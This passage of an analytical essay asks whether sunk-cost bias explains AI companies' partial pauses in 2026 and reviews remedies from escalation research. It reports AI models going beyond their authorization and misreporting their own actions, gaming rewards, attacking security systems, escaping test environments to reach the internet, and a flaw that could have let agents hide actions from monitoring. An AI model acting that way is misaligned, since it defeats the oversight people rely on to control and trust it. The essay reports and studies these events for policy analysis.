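| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Partly restored soon, the rest case by case | Customer products |
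| OpenAI, announced August 18 | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, same announcement | Largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | As above |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly for internal ones, longer for external ones; both running again by August 31 | Other evaluations, customer products |
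| Anthropic, same disclosure | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | Lower-risk training, customer products |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Customer products, new releases, security tests using agents |
| OpenAI, September 28 | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | GPT-6 Astra, and work on later models |

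All seven responses were mild. The September pause came closest to a full halt, but customers could still use OpenAI's models throughout. Since October 1, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that its new requirements slow down releases.

### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI's stated reasons in August were about the future. It wrote that its monitoring, security and *alignment* (making AI systems behave as intended and accept human oversight) had to stay ahead of the growing risks, and that it wanted time to meet that standard. When it went ahead with GPT-6 Astra in September, it cited test results. In one test, models were given extremely hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in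 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Anthropic had a more specific argument for pausing only part of its training. It suspected that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had partly caused the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. If flawed environments are a major cause, it makes sense to pause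 and repair those first. But Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and it says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

Both companies disclosed some costs. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. These are costs of the mild measures themselves, and any part still to come counts under the forward-looking rule. Neither company cited past spending on models or data centers as a reason to continue in OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1 or Anthropic's of August 31.

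That is only weak evidence against the sunk-cost effect. Senator Denton cited past spending to defend his canal, but an AI company explaining how it will prevent another break-in has no reason to mention what it has already spent, even if its executives discuss it privately.

### Calls to slow down and the government's answer

Employees and executives called for action beyond pauses at their own companies. Anthropic says many of its employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. The company wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and several other heads of AI companies supported the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’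 Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI had also written that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

President Trump refused to slow AI down, saying on September 26 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Earlier in the month he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.

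The federal government had played a similarly small part in OpenAI's decision in August to delay GPT-6 Astra. A White House official said the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In Germany in 2011, by contrast, the authorities ordered the shutdown.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, came closer to demanding a halt. He sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a state court for an order against the company. Engadget reports that the order would stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, whereas Asianet Newsable says it would stop the company from deploying them without outside safety checks. A ban on training would apply earlier in development than a ban on deployment, but neither would shut down the models that customers already use.

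The sunk-cost effect does little to explain Trump's refusal, since he had no large federal investment to justify. He had economic reasons to keep the industry growing. For example, OpenAI announced in August that it had joined an 8-gigawatt data-center project in southern Ohio, which it expects to support 35,000 construction jobs. Trump had also publicly backed fast AI development, so changing course might have embarrassed him, but then he would have been protecting his reputation rather than trying to justify money already spent.

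### Does the sunk-cost effect explain the mild measures?

In the earlier model of a delayed halt, a leader with a write-off penalty adopts a mild measure as promptly as an unbiased leader but then sticks with it for too long. The events of 2026 fit the first half of that prediction, but they would also fit an unbiased leader who thought the risk was still too low for a full halt. Which of the two describes OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how large the risk was, and neither company estimated the chance of a catastrophe in its posts.

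The response was arguably proportionate. The known harm was mostly break-ins and unauthorized access, which is serious but far short of a catastrophe. The companies identified specific weaknesses, stopped the work that those weaknesses made dangerous, and restarted it after making repairs. OpenAI also paused more widely after the September incident than it had before, as a company taking account of new evidence would.

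But the repairs may not have been enough. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. If monitoring can fail without the company noticing, a mild measure that relies on it may remove less risk than the company thinks. Such a mistake could be honest, like that of the pilots who overestimated the visibility.

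Option value explains the pauses particularly well. During the September pause, OpenAI was in much the same position as the owner who closes a plant while engineers look for a fault. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them get out of closed environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

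Competition explains these decisions less well. It gives a company a reason to keep any pause short, and a reason to ask for rules that also bind its rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause when its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, and it defended the change by discussing what happens when one developer pauses and others don't. Yet competition didn't stop OpenAI from announcing its August pause days after Anthropic had said it didn't need one, or from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5.

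Pausing may even have helped OpenAI compete. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have hurt the sale. Self-interest can therefore lead a company to slow down as well as to carry on.

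Expected revenue is the simplest explanation for which models the companies kept running. They paused work on models that were not yet earning money and kept running the ones customers paid for. OpenAI's forecast that its revenue would triple in 2027 implies about $35 billion for 2026. At that rate, switching off all its products for the 11 days of the September pause would have cost about $1 billion in sales. Pausing training did not immediately reduce sales, although it delayed later products.

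The sunk-cost effect would also lead a company to protect its finished models, because it has already paid to train them. In 2026 the models that had cost a lot to train were also bringing in the money, so sunk costs and revenue would both lead companies to protect the same models. A company's behavior would distinguish the two explanations only if it kept an expensive model running after customers had lost interest in it, or switched off one that was cheap to train and still sold well.

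### What the shelved model shows

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like good evidence against the sunk-cost effect. The model was weeks from release and better than its predecessor at writing and at complex jobs. In Arkes and Blumer's airline scenario, most people chose to finish a plane that was 90 percent complete, and Astra was probably closer to completion than that.

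The evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI kept the most reusable part of the model. It plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same *base model*, the trained network to which a company applies further training such as reinforcement learning (RL). Jain said that OpenAI would look for the cause of the problems and use RL to reward better behavior. The base model therefore has a high salvage value, and OpenAI wrote off only the work specific to this version when it shelved the release.

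OpenAI has not published the real figures, but suppose the base model cost $2 billion and the further training and launch preparations cost $300 million. Abandoning everything would mean writing off $2.3 billion, while keeping the base model would reduce the write-off to $300 million, or 13 percent of the total. If a leader's write-off penalty shrank in the same proportion, the penalty of 200 in the earlier model would fall to 26, and the delay would fall from 1.8 doublings of the risk to 0.4. Even a leader strongly averse to write-offs might have shelved this AI model quickly.

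In the tent experiment, people also gave up the project somewhat more readily when a roofer could use the material. OpenAI could itself reuse the work it had put into GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it was saying it had held back the model because it needed more time, which sounds more like a postponement than a loss.

Launching the model might also have been bad business. A product that misleads its users and goes beyond its instructions could have driven away OpenAI's customers, and it would have helped Florida's lawsuit. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, so the company had something nearly as good to sell in the meantime. An executive who cared only about future profit could easily have made the same decision.

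In February, months before the incidents became public, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it permanently discarded three days of RL training and resumed from an earlier saved version. The discarded training had no salvage value, which makes this a cleaner example of a company ignoring a sunk cost. But three days of training is a small loss, and accepting it protected the much larger investment in the rest of the model. Both cases show that AI companies can write off a small part of a program while continuing the rest, but neither involved abandoning a whole program.

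### What evidence could settle the question

The seven mild measures taken by two companies are weak evidence about whether bias was the cause. Suppose a biased leader would choose a mild measure 90 percent of the time in situations like these, and an unbiased leader 80 percent. Seven mild measures in a row would then raise the chance that the leader is biased from 50 to 70 percent. That calculation treats the seven as independent decisions, but they came from two companies within about ten weeks, and several were parts of the same decision. If they count as one case, the chance rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

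A larger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had spent less, because no similar lab faced the same incidents with a tenth of the money invested. Companies also choose what to disclose, so the known cases may leave out labs that found a problem and carried on without telling anyone.

Comparing founders with their successors could provide better evidence, much as Guenzel compared companies before and after a change of chief executive. If new leaders of AI companies stopped risky programs sooner than founders did, given the same warnings and expected revenue, that would suggest responsibility for the spending affects the decision to stop. Altman and Amodei both co-founded the companies they run, so neither company can yet provide this comparison. A change of leader would also be hard to interpret if the board had chosen the successor to slow the company down.

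Researchers would get more cases from inside the companies. A large lab carries out many training runs, and people move between teams, so some managers inherit a run that somebody else started. If managers who started their runs and managers who inherited them received the same warning at the same stage, a researcher could see whether the first group took longer to stop. The comparison would show only whether people favor their own projects, and preference could still be the reason for the delay.

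Isolating the effect of money already spent would require spending that differed by accident, as it did in the mergers whose price moved with the stock market. For example, a sudden jump in the price of electricity or rented chips might make one training run cost far more than a similar run six months earlier. If the price then returned to normal, finishing either run would cost the same. A company that was slower to stop the more expensive run, at the same level of risk, would be showing the sunk-cost effect. The labs have the records to check this but little reason to publish them. A lawsuit such as Florida's could make some of them public.

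Two future events would also help explain the companies' responses. One is a binding agreement among all the leading companies to slow down together. A company that had resisted a longer pause only because of its rivals should then accept one, while a company that was protecting its past spending should keep resisting. Lost revenue would still be a reason to resist, so the agreement would mainly test whether competition was the cause. The other event is a clear rise in the danger. If the companies' own risk estimates went well past the level at which a full halt is the best option, and they responded with yet another partial pause, that response would be much harder to call proportionate. Researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was past spending, future revenue or a failure to count the harm to other people.

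## What helps decision-makers stop in time

An organization can guard against stopping too late without knowing whether past spending, future revenue or a leader's reputation would cause the delay. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news about a losing project. The most effective were setting minimum targets and changing course if the project missed them, making failure less threatening to the person in charge, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of on the outcome.

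The evidence for judging people on how they decide has since weakened. Two later experiments found no effect of holding people accountable for either their reasoning or their results. The first of these copied the original procedure as closely as possible.

### Limits set in advance

A leader who sets a stopping limit before a project starts doesn't yet have losses to avoid or mistakes to defend. If the project later reaches that limit, the leader has to justify continuing, rather than stopping.

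Managers seem poor at setting limits for themselves. In an experiment on a new product launch, managers who committed to their own stopping rule were hardly better at stopping, perhaps because they found it hard to define an accurate rule for a complex market. A rule from a well-informed outsider worked better, and it also made managers less likely to interpret new information too favorably.

A limit can also end a project too soon. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set a mental budget for each type of expense and track their spending against it. His evidence includes a laboratory study with real money. According to Fennema (2008), Heath's undergraduates sometimes stopped investing even when future benefits exceeded future costs. Suppose a team has spent its whole $10 million budget and needs another $1 million to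 finish a product worth $3 million. If the team kept to its budget, it would stop, even though the product is worth more than the remaining cost. A research project by Schulz-Hardt, funded by the German research foundation DFG, was motivated by the same worry that remedies for escalation could end projects that would have recovered.

A spending limit is therefore a poor safeguard against dangerous AI. It would stop a safe model that ran over budget and let a dangerous one continue if it was cheap to train. A limit on measured risk, or on a specific event such as an escape from a test environment, fits the forward-looking rule better.

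Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, used to contain such a limit, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

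Anthropic's reason, that rivals might carry on while it paused, concerns future consequences and can be a good one. In the earlier model of a delayed halt, halting was best once the chance of a catastrophe passed 1.6 percent. If rivals would cause three-quarters of the remaining harm anyway, one company's halt would avoid only a quarter of it, and the threshold for halting would rise to 6.4 percent.

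The news site Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The main objection to the new policy is that a company far ahead of its rivals could pause even without a pledge, so a pledge matters most when the race is close. A lead is also hard to measure, and the company measuring it would lose revenue by pausing. Every other lab can give the same reason for carrying on. Still, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026 without the pledge, so voluntary pauses did not end altogether.

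The same model shows why a pledge is weak if a company can revise it with little loss. The leader in that model had a write-off penalty of $200 billion and halted only at 5.6 percent. Suppose the leader had pledged to halt at 1.6 percent. At that point, halting would still look $200 billion worse to the leader than the mild measure, so the leader would break the pledge if they valued the lost trust at less than $200 billion. The lost trust would then be a sunk cost, so the pledge would no longer make a difference and the leader would halt at 5.6 percent as before.

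### A different person for the second decision

A newcomer has no earlier decision to justify or late discovery to hide. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) concluded from bank records that turnover among top managers had the same effect. This fits Guenzel's study of mergers, where past costs had less influence after the chief executive had left.

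In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tried this remedy with a hypothetical decision on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The participants read that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a client and had spent $60,000 of it, but that the sale would probably go to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of earning back the full $100,000. Half read that they had authorized the money themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. Some were also told that the original decision showed good judgment, and others that it showed poor judgment.

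| Who authorized the money, and the feedback | Chose to continue | Lowest chance of success they would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, praised | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| Participant, criticized | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| Predecessor, praised | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| Predecessor, criticized | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Changing the person made little difference overall, as half of the participants continued with their own decision and 45 percent continued with a predecessor's. But the newcomers' average answers, in the last column, were very close to the forward-looking rule. Spending $40,000 to earn $100,000 breaks even at a 40 percent chance of success, and newcomers required about that chance on average, whatever the feedback. People who had made the decision themselves were too ready to continue after praise and too ready to stop after criticism. But individual answers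 varied widely, and nearly half of the newcomers still took a gamble that cost $40,000 and would return $20,000 on average.

Barton and colleagues advise companies to keep the original decision-makers and present bad results to them in a negative light. That goes too far, because judging by their own answers, participants who read criticism would have dropped some projects worth finishing. The experiment also changed the wording of the choice along with the feedback, so it can't show which change mattered. Participants who read praise could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those who read criticism had to "accept a loss" of $60,000.

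The finding also seems to contradict Simonson and Staw, who found that people abandoned a failing project more easily when failure was less threatening. One possible explanation is that praise for a decision suggests the project may still succeed, while a promise that nobody will lose their job over it does not. If so, a board that wants a chief executive to stop should offer job security without defending the original plan.

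Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) re-examined the question in two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* FORRT's atlas lists their work as the mixed replication of Staw's study, which is weak evidence for a step as disruptive as replacing a leader. The benefit may also be small. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had inherited a failing division gave it only 17 percent less than people who had chosen it themselves.

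An AI company would probably gain little by handing the decision to a successor who had supported the program from the start, given the effect of preference that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found.

### Outside monitoring

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions and found that changing the decision-maker and supervising more closely both reduced escalation. But the threat of intervention also made some decision-makers reluctant to downgrade borrowers to a riskier category.

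Suppose a bank sends in a supervisor whenever a loan officer rates a borrower 6 or higher on a ten-point risk scale. An officer who wants to keep control of a troubled loan has a reason to rate it 5. The supervisor helps with the loans that officers rate 6 or higher, but the bank may learn about other troubled loans later than it would have without the rule.

A threshold that triggers an AI halt gives a lab's staff an incentive to estimate the risk as below it. The incentive is stronger than for a threshold that triggers only a supervisor's visit, because a halt is more disruptive. If a lab must halt at an estimated risk of 1.6 percent, and several defensible methods give estimates between 1 and 3 percent, its staff have a reason to prefer the method that gives 1 percent. They could do this without lying or even noticing. The lab could reduce the problem by fixing the method in advance and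 by having people with nothing to lose from a halt estimate the risk. Requiring smaller steps at lower levels of risk would also help, since a slightly higher estimate would then have less drastic consequences.

Outside evaluators could fill that role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to them unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

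Embedded evaluators could see test results before a company decides how to present them, which should make it harder for the company to choose a convenient method. METR and Redwood Research have shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. But evaluators who depend on a company for pay or access may hesitate to report a risk that would stop its main product. If they can only advise, the people with the most to lose by stopping still make the decision.

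### Making continuation the choice that needs a case

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring *safety cases* before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal would make stopping the default, whereas a run now normally continues until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

Requiring a safety case before a training run can continue matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are dangerous, and tests can prove the danger in only half of those 10. Under the usual practice, runs continue unless tests prove them dangerous, so five dangerous runs continue. Now suppose each run needs a safety case, and reviewers accept 80 percent of the cases for safe runs and mistakenly accept 20 percent of those for dangerous ones. Only two dangerous runs continue, but the rule also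 holds up 18 safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a dangerous run could do.

No direct evidence yet shows how safety cases affect escalation, but they could backfire. They make continuing the active choice, and Feldman and Wong's participants favored the active choice. Like the written justification in Staw's experiment, a safety case may also commit its writers to the project, so a team that spends weeks arguing that its model is safe may find it harder to change its mind later. The reviewers should therefore be people who did not write the case and have no stake in the run.

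### Advice from AI systems

An AI adviser has no career to protect, and a company can get its opinion within minutes. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran four studies with 6,500 trials to test whether OpenAI's model o4-mini is prone to escalation. The first study repeated Staw's experiment. The table compares the model's results with those of the people in Dhanda and colleagues' replication.

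| Average amount given to the division funded first, in $ million | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, good results | 11.49 | 14.41 |
| Inherited choice, good results | 9.02 | 14.19 |
| Own choice, bad results | 8.41 | 4.65 |
| Inherited choice, bad results | 6.99 | 5.18 |

The model moved money away from failing divisions much more sharply than people did, and slightly more sharply when it had made the first choice itself. That small difference may come from a warning that the model's job depended on sound judgment, which the instructions included only when the model had made the first choice. As in Staw's experiment, giving less to a failing division isn't necessarily the better decision.

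In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who planned either to reinvest in the original division or to shift the money to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 cases (26 percent). But in 492 of those 520 cases, the model approved a plan to shift money away from the original division. It backed only 28 of the 1,000 plans to reinvest, all after good results, when reinvesting isn't escalation.

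The coding of this study may have a more serious problem. According to the published figures, the model approved moving money away from a recovering division 86 percent of the time, but from a failing one only 13 percent. It did the reverse in the first study, when it divided the money itself, so the second study is weak evidence either way.

The third study had two AI agents exchange three rounds of messages about an investment that was doing badly. When they decided together as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99 percent). When one decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46 percent). An experiment with people also found that group decisions amplify escalation. But the AI study had no comparison trials in which the investment did well, and some of its published averages can't be right. One division's average share of the money is listed as 0.462 in one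 arrangement and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. Given the number of trials in each arrangement, the overall average should be about 0.73.

In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The character was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave that division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. The study again had no comparison, such as the same executive without the personal troubles. The stock options also gave the character a personal financial reason to invest, so the result doesn't isolate sunk-cost bias.

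All of this concerns one model from April 2025, and newer models may behave differently. A later paper, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested three other models, all now old, and grouped sunk costs with three other biases of judgment. Instructions meant to counter the bias made the models' answers in that group about 4 percentage points less accurate. The paper did not test escalation, but its result suggests that telling a model to ignore sunk costs may not be enough.

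It would be safer for the company to give a fresh copy of the model the expected future results of each option, without saying who started the program or what it cost. This might help human decision-makers too, since experiments have found a smaller sunk-cost effect when people see explicit estimates of future returns. An AI company also faces the problem that the model advising it may be the one under suspicion, or a closely related one.

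### Ranking the remedies

Most of the remedies with the best evidence would not be the fastest to work. This ranking is a judgment, and 1 is best.

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Fit to a decision within hours |
|---|---|---|
| A different person decides | 1 | 5 |
| Outside monitoring | 2 | 3 |
| Limits set in advance | 3 | 1 |
| Advice from AI systems | 4 | 4 |
| Continuation needs a safety case | 5 | 2 |

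Having a different person decide whether to continue ranks first because records from banks and mergers agree with some of the experiments, but even here the evidence is only moderate. Monitoring is supported by evidence from real lending decisions, but fewer studies have tested it. The evidence on AI advice covers what a model recommends, not whether human leaders would stop sooner after hearing it.

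In an emergency, a limit works fastest because the company has already made the hard decision. A safety case can work almost as fast if the company treats it as a condition for running the system. If an agent escapes from an environment that the case described as closed, the case no longer holds, and the run stops without anyone having to write a new argument. Evaluators can help within hours only if they are already inside the company and have the authority to act. Appointing and briefing a new leader would take too long, so the company would have to choose someone in advance who had not started the program.

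The first halt could also be short. The hypothetical data center with $16 billion of chips and buildings would lose about $27 million in earnings over two days, a small price for the time to bring in the slower remedies. The limit still shouldn't be so low that it triggers constantly, because managers who have wrongly stopped one project may be more willing to persist with the next.
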